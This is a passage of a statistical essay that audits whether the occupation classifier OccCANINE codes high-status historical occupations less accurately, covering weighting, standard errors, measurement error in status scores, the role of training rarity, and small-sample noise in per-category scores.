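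For a slope as shallow as OccCANINE's, the choice between a straight line and a logistic curve makes little difference. If accuracy is 95 per cent for an occupation halfway between servants and judges, a straight line with the later slope predicts 97.2 per cent for servants and 92.8 per cent for judges. A logistic curve with the same slope at the midpoint predicts 96.8 and 92.3 per cent. The straight line is easier to interpret because its slope is a difference in percentage points. A logistic curve would be the better choice for a classifier whose accuracy changes more steeply with status, or for one that handles many categories perfectly and fails completely on others.

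### One vote for each code

The regressions give every code the same weight, however many people it covers. In the 2024 evaluation data, 524 of the 1,452 codes that occurred accounted for 99 per cent of the records. The other 928 codes shared about 10,000 records, an average of 11 each. Rare codes therefore strongly influence the slope even though they cover few people.

Equal weighting is suitable for testing whether the classifier has learned high-status and low-status occupations equally well. It is less suitable for testing whether high-status people are more likely to receive a wrong code, because the answer could depend on a few large occupations. The slopes for these two questions could even have opposite signs. Suppose the classifier is poor at a hundred rare high-status professions but excellent at merchants, who outnumber all of them together. An equally weighted regression would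 show a problem at the top of the social scale, although most high-status people in the archive would have the correct code. Weighting each code by its number of test records would make the regression better suited to the second question and reduce the influence of performance figures based on very few records.

### Robust standard errors

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that the dots scatter equally widely around all parts of the line. This is unlikely for occupation codes. A code with five test records can easily score 0.6 or 1, while a code with 50,000 will stay close to its true level. Dahl and colleagues therefore used heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which allow the scatter to vary. In its simplest form, the formula for the status slope without the training count is

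standard error² = Σ(sₕ − s̄)²eₕ² / [Σ(sₕ − s̄)²]²

where sₕ is the status of code h, s̄ is the average status and eₕ is the code's estimated residual. A large residual matters more at the ends of the status scale, where it can tilt the line, than in the middle.

In the earlier example with five occupations, this formula gives a standard error of 0.02 instead of 0.04, because the two largest residuals belong to occupations in or near the middle. The robust formula tends to underestimate standard errors in small samples, so five points are too few to trust it, but a thousand codes are normally enough.

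The robust formula still assumes that the codes are independent. Neighbouring HISCO codes probably are not, since they share vocabulary and the classifier confuses them. For example, the classifier is likely to do badly on both of the codes that could apply to a "constable", and those codes also have similar status. If such clusters are common, the 1,055 codes contain less information than 1,055 unrelated ones would, and the reported standard errors are too small. An auditor can allow for this with clustered standard errors, which treat all codes with the same first two or three digits as one group. In the later audit, a slightly larger standard error would be enough to remove the star from the status slope.

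### The codes left out

The 2024 regression contains 1,005 of the 1,452 codes that occurred in the evaluation data. Almost a third are missing, most likely because they have no HISCAM score. The later regression contains 1,055 of the 1,919 codes that the classifier can return. The rest either have no score or do not occur in the test data.

Most of the missing codes are probably rare, since HISCAM scores depend on finding an occupation in family records. If the classifier does badly on these codes and they tend to be high or low in status, the published slope would miss part of the pattern. Checking this requires giving each missing code a score, such as that of the most similar occupation that has one.

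One common code without a status score is −1, which OccCANINE gives to entries that contain no occupation. The November 2025 slides of Dahl and colleagues show that these entries can be difficult to classify. In a set of British bankruptcy records from outside the training data, accuracy was 63.8 per cent overall and 72.0 per cent after the developers removed the entries with no occupation. In records from the Danish West Indies, the figures were 64.5 and 73.2 per cent. By subtraction, the classifier correctly coded only about half of the removed entries, which made up around 40 per cent of each archive. A status regression cannot include these people, but mistakes about who had an occupation could matter a great deal in a study of poverty or women's work.

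### Error in the status score

HISCAM scores are estimates, and errors in them make the status slope look flatter than it is. If performance falls with status, some middling occupations will appear near the top of the scale only because their scores are too high. The classifier performs better on them than on occupations that are truly high-status, so they pull up the right-hand end of the line. Middling occupations whose scores are too low pull down the left-hand end in the same way.

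If the errors are unrelated to true status and to performance, the regression on average gives

observed slope = true slope × λ

λ = variance of true status / (variance of true status + variance of the errors)

The factor λ, called the reliability of the score, is 1 for a perfect score and approaches 0 as the score's errors grow. Errors in the performance figures add scatter and make the slope less certain but, unlike errors in the score, do not bias it towards zero.

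Research on social mobility offers evidence that HISCAM contains a good deal of error. In *Three new occupational status indices for England and Wales, 1800–1939*, Clark, Cummins and Curtis compared existing HISCAM scales with three new indices. Two are the English indices described earlier, CCC (from marriages) and CCC2 (from schooling and wealth), which use a finer list of occupations than HISCO. The third, CCC-HISCO, re-estimates the British HISCAM scale with 30 times as much data. Fathers' and sons' status correlated more strongly on all three than on the HISCAM scales, which implies less social mobility.

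Random errors in a status score weaken the correlation between fathers and sons, just as they flatten a regression line, so a higher correlation suggests a more accurate score. But other things can also raise the correlation. A father and son with the same occupation share the same score and the same error, so they match however inaccurate the score is. An index built from English marriages also has an advantage when tested on English families. This advantage is less of a concern with CCC2, which does not use family ties to rank occupations and still did better than HISCAM.

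The father-son comparison does not give a value of λ for HISCAM across occupation codes, but a rough calculation shows how much measurement error could matter. CCC and CCC2 correlate at 0.86. If both measure the same thing with independent errors of equal size, each has a reliability of 0.86. HISCAM's is probably lower. With a reliability of 0.86, the later audit's slope of −0.0005 would imply a true slope of about −0.0006, and the gap between servants and judges would grow from 4.4 to 5.1 percentage points. With a reliability of 0.5, the gap would be 8.8 points.

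Equal weighting makes the problem worse, because rare occupations, which have the least certain scores, count as much as common ones. However, if the HISCAM score for a group of merged rare occupations is the correct average for that group, the merging makes the slope less precise without biasing it towards zero.

Correcting for reliability divides both the slope and its standard error by λ, so the p-value does not change. A more accurate score would be more useful than a correction because it would reduce the measurement error. CCC-HISCO already assigns scores to HISCO codes, so Dahl and colleagues could repeat the regression for their English records by replacing one column of data.

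## Category frequency: confounder or mediator

Classifiers usually do worse on categories with few training examples, and in OccCANINE's data high-status occupations have fewer examples than low-status ones. Rarity alone could therefore produce a negative status slope, even if the program coded high-status occupations just as accurately as equally rare low-status ones. Dahl and colleagues conclude that scarce training data is the main reason for the slope in their later audit, but their figures suggest it accounts for only about a fifth of the slope. The whole disparity affects historians who use the codes, whatever its cause.

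### Why rare categories are harder to learn

A classifier that has seen few members of a category has also seen few of the ways in which records describe them. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in an occupation appear under an unusual job title. The chance that this title occurs at least once among n training examples is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

A title that makes up 2 per cent of an occupation's records has a 33 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 randomly drawn training examples, and a 98 per cent chance in 200. OccCANINE's performance drops to around 80 per cent on strings that never occur in its training data, so an occupation with many unfamiliar titles should have lower recall. Processing text letter by letter helps with misspelt versions of known titles, but much less with titles that resemble nothing in the training set.

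Ambiguous entries cause a different problem. Suppose clerks wrote "agent" for 2,000 of the 10,000 people in a common occupation and for 80 of the 100 people in a rare one. A program given only this word makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the common occupation. It then classifies about 96 per cent of the agents correctly, but misses 80 of the 100 people in the rare occupation. Ten times as many training records in the same proportions would not help, because the common occupation would still be the better guess. More records can help when a program has seen too few examples of an occupation, but when a much larger occupation shares the same wording, they help only if the entries contain more information.

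Many of OccCANINE's errors are close contests of this kind. When Dahl and colleagues let the program suggest two answers instead of one, the share of entries with a correct suggestion rose from about 96 per cent to more than 98 per cent. The second suggestion is therefore correct for about half of the entries that the first gets wrong. The two suggestions may still be far apart in HISCO, since more than half of all errors have the wrong first digit.

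### Rare categories in current models

Dahl and colleagues plotted OccCANINE's performance on each code against the code's frequency in the training data and drew a smooth curve. Performance declines among the rarer codes in both the April 2024 version and the latest one. In the latest version, it still averages around 90 per cent among the codes that make up the rarest 1 per cent of the data, but the corresponding error rate of 10 per cent is about two and a half times the program's overall rate. Performance is also lower for rarer codes in the later regression, by about four percentage points for a code with ten training examples compared with one of equal status with 100,000.

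Other recent classifiers decline much more steeply. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) sorted US patents into technology categories, some far more common than others. They trained their models on 50,250 patents from 2006 to 2017 and tested them on 10,000 from 2019. After standard training, the best of their conventional classifiers, BERT-for-Patents, did reasonably well on the pooled labels (micro F1 of 0.592) but badly on the typical category (macro F1 of 0.208).

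Category frequency can still affect large language models, even though training on general text teaches them something about most subjects before they see any labelled examples. In the patent study, Emer and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3.5-9B a few examples in its instructions, and it had a macro F1 of 0.320. This was higher than the conventional classifier's, although its micro F1 was lower. Frequency mattered again once they trained the model on the patents. The rank correlation between a category's training count and its F1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.29 for the trained language model and 0.24 for an improved version of BERT-for-Patents. Part of each correlation is arithmetic, because rarer categories have a lower F1 even when error rates are the same.

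*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models in general. Larger models and training sets have improved average performance, but models still fail on infrequent knowledge, and common ways of testing them hide these failures.

Accuracy on a category can depend on more than that category's own training count. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests how well small language models understand rare words after training on either 10 million or 100 million words. Models with the larger training set did better even on words that occurred equally often in both sets, because they had learned more about the surrounding language and could make better use of a few examples. OccCANINE may benefit in the same way. From millions of records about farmers and servants, it learns spelling and sentence patterns that also occur in records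 about judges, which could be why it does well on rare codes.

Langezaal and colleagues tried to remove training counts by using a program that learns nothing from coded records about how common each occupation is. The program looks up candidate occupations in the official index of ISCO-88, a modern classification, and a language model then chooses among them. On 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma patients and comparison patients in East Asia, accuracy still ranged from 13.6 per cent for managers to 69.8 per cent for professionals and 84.4 per cent for the armed forces. Managers and professionals both rank high socially, so this variation does not follow a simple status gradient.

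The wrong codes suggest why large differences remain. The program coded 2.3 per cent of bookkeepers correctly and 55.5 per cent as accounting and bookkeeping clerks. ISCO-88 separates these occupations by skill level, which people seldom mention when they describe their jobs. Accuracy could also be low for common categories. A general code for market gardeners and crop growers covered 7.1 per cent of all records, but the program assigned it correctly only 3.9 per cent of the time. It gave almost half of these people a more specific code for field crop and vegetable growers.

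These results show that some categories are hard to classify for reasons other than their number of training examples. Frequency may still matter for OccCANINE, which learns from coded records and works with different data.

### Why high-status occupations tend to be rarer

The number of training examples for an occupation depends on how many people did the work and on how finely the classification divides it. Suppose that 5 per cent of training records describe professionals, spread over 250 codes, and 20 per cent describe servants and labourers, spread over 50 codes. The average code for servants and labourers then has 20 times as many examples as the average professional code, because the group has four times as many records and a fifth as many codes.

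HISCO divides professional work quite finely. Professional and technical occupations take up two of the ten first digits, 0 and 1, while all farming, fishing and forestry shares the digit 6. Engineers have separate codes for their specialisms, and another code, 02000, for those whose specialism is unknown. When a clerk wrote only "engineer", the record therefore went to the general code, which made the specialised codes even rarer.

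But HISCO also divides manual production finely, and many of those codes are rare too. The 2.4 per cent drop in training examples per HISCAM point implied by the 2024 regressions is therefore an average with many exceptions.

Training counts also reflect which archives researchers had already coded. In the April 2024 data that Dahl and colleagues describe, Danish censuses supplied 30 per cent of the records and English marriage certificates another 22 per cent. About 51,000 records came from research on higher technical education in Denmark and Sweden, which probably added engineers. If more projects of this kind had contributed data, some high-status occupations would have been much less rare in training, even though they were no more common in the past.

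### Two causal diagrams

In the 2024 versions of their paper, Dahl and colleagues wrote that it was "contestable" whether the training count is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. With status as the supposed cause, the two possibilities are:

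Confounder: status ← rarity → lower performance

Mediator: status → rarity → lower performance

Status might also affect performance in other ways, for example if high-status people had vaguer job titles. That would add a direct arrow from status to performance in either diagram.

The argument that rarity is a mediator has four steps:

1. High positions are few partly because they are high. A town needs only a few judges, and the cost of education kept most people out of the professions.
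2. Occupations with few members leave few records for a classifier to learn from.
3. A classifier makes more errors when it has fewer examples.
4. Status therefore lowers performance by way of rarity, and a regression that holds the training count fixed removes part of the effect of status.

The argument that rarity is a confounder reverses the relationship between status and size:

1. The size of an occupation depends on technology, the demand for labour and how finely HISCO divides the work, as well as on status.
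2. Size can in turn affect status. People with a scarce skill can charge more for it, and an occupation may lose standing as it expands.
3. Small occupations have few training examples, so the classifier makes more errors on them.
4. Some of the association between status and errors would therefore exist even if status affected neither rarity nor errors, and a regression should hold the training count fixed to remove it.

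The confounder argument has to treat the training count as a stand-in for the historical size of an occupation, because a training set assembled in the twenty-first century cannot have influenced the standing of nineteenth-century judges. It is also hard to show that an occupation's size affected its status in general, whereas restricted entry to the professions clearly limited their numbers. The mediator account is therefore more plausible for occupations such as judge. Both accounts could still be partly true, because size and status may have influenced each other over time.

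The regression gives the same slopes whether rarity is a mediator or a confounder, so it cannot show which one rarity is. If rarity is a mediator, the slope without controlling for rarity measures the total effect of status, and the controlled slope measures the part of that effect that does not pass through rarity. If rarity is a confounder, the uncontrolled slope mixes the effect of status with a spurious association due to rarity, and the controlled slope is the better estimate. Both interpretations assume that no other important variable is missing.

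How finely HISCO divides an area of work could confound the relationship between training count and error, because fine divisions reduce the number of examples per code and create similar codes that the classifier can confuse. Suppose a high-status and a low-status occupation have the same training count. If high-status occupations usually have fewer members, the high-status code may have reached that count only because it is broader, and a broad code may have fewer similar codes to be confused with. Holding the count fixed would then favour high-status occupations and could hide a negative effect of status. This might have contributed to the positive controlled slopes in the 2024 audit, but the published figures are not enough to test it.

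The choice of causal diagram matters less to someone who only wants to know how errors vary with status. Historians use the classifier with the training data it had, so if it miscodes judges more often than servants, their data contain that difference even when the training counts fully explain it. The slope estimated without controlling for category frequency describes this disparity, and adding the control helps to explain it.

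### How much of the slope rarity explains

The omitted-variable formula links the two status slopes. It comes from substituting a regression of the log training count on status into the equation for performance. The part of the uncontrolled slope due to rarity is γ × δ, where γ is the coefficient on the log training count and δ is the change in that log count per HISCAM point. With γ from the later audit and δ from 2024, this part is about a fifth of the later slope.

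This estimate assumes that status and training counts had much the same relationship in both audits, but the later table also limits how much of the slope rarity can explain, whatever the value of δ. Before rounding, a published slope of −0.0005 could be anywhere from −0.00055 to −0.00045, and one of −0.0004 anywhere from −0.00045 to −0.00035. The slope therefore shrank by at most 36 per cent, from −0.00055 to −0.00035, and may hardly have changed.

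The formula also shows how strongly status and rarity would have to be related for rarity to explain more. The next table uses the later audit's γ and compares the predicted training counts of judges and servants.

| Share of the later slope due to rarity | Fewer training examples per HISCAM point | Predicted training count of judges relative to servants |
|---|---|---|
| About a fifth (2024 relationship) | 2.4% | 1/8 |
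| Half | 5.4% | about 1/140 |
| All | 10.5% | about 1/18,000 |

Dahl and colleagues write that the apparent effect of status "is driven primarily by the relative scarcity of training data" for some high-status occupations. The regression table does not support this claim. For scarcity to account for even half of the slope, status and training count would have to be more than twice as strongly related as they were in 2024. The claim would have fit the 2024 accuracy slope better, since rarity more than accounted for it, but the developers found no significant slope at that time.

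Their reasoning relies on the loss of statistical significance. The uncontrolled slope is about 1.7 standard errors from zero and the controlled slope about 1.3, so the p-value rises from around 10 per cent to around 18 per cent. The controlled slope has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.0010 to +0.0002, which includes both zero and the original slope of −0.0005. A slope of −0.0008 fits the data as well as zero does, because both are equally far from the estimate of −0.0004.

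A better test is whether the product γδ, the part of the slope that goes through rarity, differs from zero. If we treat δ as known, the standard error of γ gives this part an interval from about −0.00019 to −0.00002. The interval excludes zero, so there is reasonable evidence that rarity contributes to the slope, but no comparable evidence that it contributes most of it.

The log training count may be a poor measure of what the classifier has learned, which is a point in the developers' favour. A thousand copies of "farmer" count as a thousand examples but teach the classifier less than a thousand different descriptions would. Extra examples may also help a lot at very low counts and very little above a few hundred, a pattern that a straight line in log(n) would miss. In either case, the regression would remove only part of the effect of rarity, and the true share could be larger than a fifth.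 The developers could test this with data they already have by replacing the training count with the number of distinct descriptions per code, and the straight line with a smooth curve.

### Comparing groups at equal frequency

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine the same problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes for groups of people. They show that even the best possible model usually performs unequally when the groups differ. For example, one group may contain more cases that are hard to predict from the available information. Many researchers nonetheless treat unequal performance between groups as evidence that a model is unfair.

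Their framework uses four letters. A is a person's group, X the information that the model receives, Y the true outcome and R the model's score. A control variable V explains a performance gap if people with the same V have the same combinations of scores and outcomes in every group. In symbols,

{R, Y} ⊥ A | V

which means that R and Y together are independent of A once V is fixed. Whether a given variable can do this depends on why the groups differ, so auditors have to state their causal assumptions before they choose a control.

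Suppose two groups differ in the information X, but people with the same X have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Comparing people with the same X then removes the gap between the groups, as long as the model does not use group membership. If the model does use it, the gap is guaranteed to disappear only for the best possible model.

In label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar information in both groups. Comparing people with the same outcome then removes the gap, again as long as the model ignores group membership. Neither comparison is enough if the same information means different things in different groups, or if the same outcome shows up differently in the information. A gap can then remain even with perfect data and unlimited examples, but controlling for the score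 R explains it if the model makes the best possible predictions for each group.

Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions with simulated data. For each causal structure, they trained models on 50,000 cases and tested them on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. The researchers then used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in X explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in the income predictions than in the insurance predictions. So the same control can work for one prediction and fail for another, even within similar data.

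The proposed method for such comparisons averages performance over all records, weighted so that V has the same distribution as in the group of interest. It then compares this average with the group's actual performance. An audit of OccCANINE could do this with high-status records as the group and the training count as V. The example below uses invented figures and divides the codes into only two frequency bands.

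| | Rare codes | Common codes | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all records | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of high-status records | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy, all records | 88% | 97% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy, high-status records | 86% | 96% | 92.0% |

High-status records are 4.1 percentage points less accurate than average. They are also four times as likely to have a rare code, so the method gives every record with a rare code a weight of 4 and every other record a weight of 0.67. The weighted average is

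0.40 × 88 + 0.60 × 97 = 93.4 per cent

This is the accuracy that high-status records would have if they differed only in their mix of rare and common codes. Their actual accuracy is 92.0 per cent, which leaves a gap of 1.4 points. The difference in rarity explains the other 2.7 points.

In general, each record's weight is proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that a record with its value of V belongs to the group. This probability cannot exceed one, so no record can receive a very large weight. Weighting high-status records to resemble the whole archive instead requires dividing by this probability, so a few high-status records in very common occupations could dominate the result.

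Unlike the regression, this method does not assume that performance rises linearly with log(n). It also weights each record equally, rather than each code, so it shows how often high-status people receive a wrong code.

Occupations don't fit the framework perfectly. In the work of Pfohl and colleagues, people from different groups can have the same outcome, but in an occupation audit the correct code determines the status score, so all judges have the same score. Controlling for the correct code would therefore remove every status gap by definition, without explaining any of them. The control has to be a broader property that occupations of different status can share, such as the number of training examples or the variety of job titles.

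Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a controlled comparison can hide a badly trained model, because it may not distinguish errors that even the best model would make from errors due to poor training, including training on too few examples of a group. The warning applies especially to controlling for the training count, which directly measures how many examples the classifier had. If the classifier does worse on high-status occupations because the developers had little data on them, holding the count fixed hides the problem that an audit should find.

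A model can also predict well on the records in a dataset but poorly in the wider population if selection into the dataset depends on both the outcome and the group. OccCANINE's test records come from the same archives as its training records, so an audit on them could miss status differences in error that appear in other archives, even if it controls carefully for frequency.

### Whether rarity excuses a disparity

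Knowing that rarity causes a disparity can help developers reduce it, but does not show that they should accept it. The argument for accepting it is that almost every classifier with many categories does worse on rare ones, and developers cannot change how rare judges were in the nineteenth century. Dahl and colleagues add that human coders may also do worse on rare categories. If they do, replacing the classifier with manual coding might leave the disparity unchanged.

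These are good reasons not to infer that the developers favoured one social group. They are weaker reasons to leave the errors alone, because developers can influence training counts despite having no control over history. They can seek out archives with more members of rare occupations, or they can oversample, which means showing the classifier existing examples more often and takes little effort. Dahl and colleagues recommend further training with deliberate oversampling for users who care about particular rare occupations.

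In the patent study, Emer and colleagues combined oversampling with an asymmetric loss, which gives less weight during training to the many easy cases in which a category plainly does not apply. The macro F1 of BERT-for-Patents rose from 0.208 to 0.410 and its micro F1 rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.616, so rare categories improved a great deal without any loss in overall performance. It would be difficult to excuse the original disparity as an unavoidable result of rarity when different training removed so much of it.

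OccCANINE probably has less to gain, because its rare codes already do much better than the patent categories did. Oversampling also adds no new job titles. In the earlier example, it could make matters worse. If the developers repeated each record from the rare occupation 30 times, the training data would contain 2,400 agents in that occupation and 2,000 in the common one. The classifier would learn to choose the rare occupation for every agent. It would find the 80 people it used to miss, but it would make 2,000 new errors in the common occupation.

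No single code for a bare "agent" can be right for both occupations, so errors of this kind are easier to excuse than those the classifier makes because it never saw an ordinary title for a rare occupation. A modest number of new examples could prevent the second kind. In February 2024, Dahl and colleagues reported that less than ten minutes of additional training on Swedish strike records raised exact agreement with the existing codes to 95.5 per cent, from 80.5 per cent in an earlier check of 200 records. Some of that gain may come from learning one archive's coding habits rather than from better knowledge of rare occupations.

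Even if rare categories were no harder to classify than common ones, most of OccCANINE's estimated status slope would probably remain. On the later figures, the predicted gap between judges and servants would shrink from 4.4 to about 3.5 percentage points. If the remaining slope is not due to chance, the developers would need to find out what else makes some high-status codes difficult before they could reduce the gap further.

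The variety of descriptions within a category is one candidate. Emer and colleagues measured it by converting each patent's text into a list of numbers and calculating the average distance of a category's patents from the category's centre. More varied categories had lower F1 scores, even in a regression that controlled for training counts, test counts and the main area of technology. OccCANINE's encoder already converts job descriptions into numbers, so its developers could calculate the same measure for each HISCO code and add it to the status regression.

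## Small samples and noisy category scores

Some HISCO codes may look difficult for OccCANINE only by chance. A code with four test records and one error has a recall of 0.75, which is poor evidence of how well the program would classify the next hundred people in that occupation. Auditors can allow for chance in several ways, but some of these methods discard the rare categories and others change what the regression estimates.

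### Training count and test count

Dahl and colleagues describe adding the log training count to their regression as "controlling for sample size". The phrase is ambiguous because each code has two sample sizes. The training count affects how well the classifier learns a code, while the test count affects how precisely the auditor can measure its performance on that code. Adding the training count lets average performance differ between rare and common codes, but every code still has the same weight in estimating the slope, whether its recall was measured on four records or 10,000.

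A code's training count and test count are easy to confuse because they rise and fall together. In OccCANINE's data, a code has about 17 training examples for every test record. If the classifier were equally good at every code, the coefficient on the training count would be zero on average, but the scores of rare codes would still scatter widely because each is calculated from few test records.

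If a code has a true recall of R and a test count of m, the standard error of its measured recall is

standard error = √(R(1 − R) / m)

For a true recall of 0.95, this gives:

| Test count | Approximate training count | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 850 | 0.031 |
| 485 | 8,200 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 0.002 |

If a classifier's true recall is 0.95, the recall measured on 10,000 test records will almost certainly be between 0.94 and 0.96. With four records, the measured recall cannot be 0.95, and it has an 81 per cent chance of being 1, a 17 per cent chance of being 0.75 and a 1 per cent chance of being 0.5 or lower.

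The formula assumes that future records will resemble the test records. Repeated copies of one description test only whether the program handles that description, so the uncertainty for an archive with different wording is larger than the table shows.

Noise in the recall figures makes the status slope less certain, and a rough calculation shows that the effect could be large. The later audit has 1,055 codes, and its slope has a standard error of 0.0003. If the codes' HISCAM scores have a standard deviation of about 15, recall typically lies about 0.15 from the regression line. Chance could move the measured recall that far for a code with a true recall of 0.90 and four test records. The developers would need to publish the test count for each code to show how much of the scatter is noise.

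### Why small categories have the most extreme scores

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a rule that Abraham de Moivre described in 1730. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people overlooked it. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates, so the low rates are not good evidence that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death can move the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest. On a plot of cancer rates against population, the dots form a triangle that is wide for counties with few people and narrow for counties with many.

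Test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools have the same pattern. The smallest 3 per cent of schools included six of the 50 best for fifth-grade reading, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, but also nine of the 50 worst. The six top schools are therefore weak evidence that small schools are better.

Occupation codes should form a similar triangle. Suppose 300 codes each have a true recall of 0.95 and four test records. About 244 would score 1, 51 would score 0.75 and four would score 0.5 or less. Lists of the best and worst codes would both consist mainly of rare occupations, even if the classifier had the same true recall for every code.

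Sampling noise can look like a status pattern when high-status occupations are rarer. Suppose high-status codes have 10 test records each and low-status codes have 80, in line with the eightfold difference in training counts between judges and servants that the 2024 regressions imply. If every code has a true recall of 0.95, about 9 per cent of the high-status codes will score below 0.85, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the low-status codes. An auditor who looked only at the worst codes would find almost only high-status occupations. A regression on all the codes avoids this mistake, because the high-status codes that score too high by chance offset those that score too low.

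### Noise that looks like inequality

Luck does not balance out in measures of how much performance varies between groups, since good and bad luck both increase the spread. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures, including the variance, the gap between the best and worst groups, and the average distance from the mean. In their simulations, all six exaggerated the true differences. For the variance, they derived the size of the error:

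expected variance of measured scores = variance of true scores + average squared standard error

In one of their simulations, 5,000 people belong to 100 groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in every group. The true variance between groups is therefore zero, but each group's measured score has a standard error of 0.057, so the scores vary by about six percentage points around their mean. Dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups exaggerated the differences further. A model could therefore appear more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups simply because there are more languages.

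The formula suggests correcting the measured variance by subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error. For very small groups, the estimate should divide by m − 1 instead of m, because dividing by m removes too little noise.

Putting a confidence interval around the corrected figure is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the data and records how much the result changes. But the data already contain noise, and resampling adds more. When there were no real differences between groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance missed the true value in every one of 1,000 simulations. Lum and colleagues then subtracted both sources of noise. Their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value in more than 99% of simulations without real differences between groups, and in 93 to 95% of simulations with them.

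The correction changed the conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared its recall between racial groups and between age groups. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up 0.1 per cent of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The data were therefore too sparse to rule out equal recall, though this does not show that the model was fair.

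Recent work still uses the gap between the best and worst groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare ordinary patient groups, such as men and women, with 15 groups that an algorithm had found in medical images. Noise widens the gap when groups are smaller or more numerous, so the comparison favoured the algorithm. But noise is unlikely to explain the main finding. In the follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the algorithm's groups. The smallest group had 223 images, so the standard error of its accuracy was two or three percentage points.

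### Minimum test counts

The simplest remedy is to leave out categories with too few test records. The meval toolbox of Sutariya and Petersen lets users set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, requires at least 100 test records per group, with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases for error rates. Even groups that meet these minimums can be small. One comparison of recall between racial groups used 43 and 31 hospital stays, from 38 and 24 patients.

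A minimum of 100 records per code would remove most of what an audit of an occupation coder is meant to examine. In OccCANINE's 2024 evaluation data, the 928 rarest codes shared about 10,000 records, so at most 100 of them could have reached the minimum. The audit would lose more than 800 of its 1,452 codes, and high-status occupations would probably lose the most. The results for the remaining codes would be more precise, but they would describe common occupations, for which the classifier has had plenty of training examples.

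An auditor can keep the records from small codes in the audit by merging those codes, for example by combining all codes with the same first three digits. But the merged occupations may differ in both status and difficulty, and the average would hide those differences.

### Weighting by precision

An auditor can also keep every code and give the precisely measured ones more weight. Weighting each code by its test count seems natural, but it assumes that noise is the only reason codes lie off the regression line. Some occupations really are harder to classify than others of the same status. If τ² is the variance of these real differences, the weight that gives the most precise slope is

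weightₕ = 1 / (τ² + R(1 − R) / mₕ)

The next table compares the two kinds of weights when recall is 0.95 and τ is 0.05, which means that true recall typically varies by five percentage points between codes of equal status. A code with four test records has a weight of 1 in both columns.

| Test count | Weight by test count | Weight by precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 5.7 |

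Testing more than about 100 records for one occupation code adds little weight. The auditor already knows the code's recall well by then, but the code still represents only one occupation, whose peculiarities may have nothing to do with status.

If an auditor estimates each standard error in these weights from the code's own score, a code with four correct records out of four appears to have no uncertainty, since R(1 − R) is zero. It would receive far too much weight, as would most codes with four test records. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by estimating one variance from all the groups together and dividing it by each group's size. For a single code, Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson confidence interval, which runs from 0.51 to 1 when all four records are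 correct.

### A model of individual records

A multilevel logistic regression uses the individual records and estimates the noise and the real differences between codes at the same time. Let yᵢₕ be 1 if the classifier finds code h in record i and 0 if it misses it. The model is

yᵢₕ = 1 with probability pₕ

log(pₕ / (1 − pₕ)) = α + β × statusₕ + γ × log(nₕ) + uₕ

uₕ ~ Normal(0, ω²)

As before, nₕ is the training count, and an auditor can leave it out to estimate the uncontrolled slope. The left-hand side of the second line is the log-odds of a correct code, which keeps predicted recall between 0 and 1. The random effect uₕ is how much easier or harder code h is than others with the same status and training count, and ω is the typical size of these differences. A code with more test records supplies more values of y, so the model estimates its recall more precisely even though the test count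 does not appear in the equations.

The status slope β is now a change in log-odds. At a recall of 95 per cent, the later audit's slope of −0.0005 corresponds to a β of about −0.011, so the odds of a correct code fall by about 1 per cent for each additional HISCAM point.

Leaving out uₕ would be a serious mistake, because the model would treat 10,000 records of one occupation as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about status, even though they share whatever makes that occupation easy or hard for the classifier. Herlihy and colleagues show how this can produce an apparent finding. They reanalysed 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers to test whether speech recognition makes more errors for some combinations of race and gender than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. They found strong evidence of such combined effects when they treated every clip as independent, with p-values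 below 0.001, but no clear evidence after averaging each speaker's clips.

The multilevel model also has drawbacks. It assumes that the random effects are normally distributed and unrelated to status, and these assumptions may fail if a few codes are almost impossible to classify. Related codes can still be hard to classify for the same reasons, so the auditor may need to add a random effect for each three-digit group. Like precision weights, the model gives common codes only somewhat more influence than rare ones, so its slope doesn't exactly describe either the typical code or the typical person.

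### Shrinking the estimates for small categories

Regression estimates a pattern across all codes, but a historian of medicine may want to know how well the classifier handles one rare occupation, such as midwives. Shrinkage improves these individual estimates by moving each measured recall towards a value that the other codes make plausible:

shrunken recall = average + w × (measured recall − average)

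w = τ² / (τ² + R(1 − R) / m)

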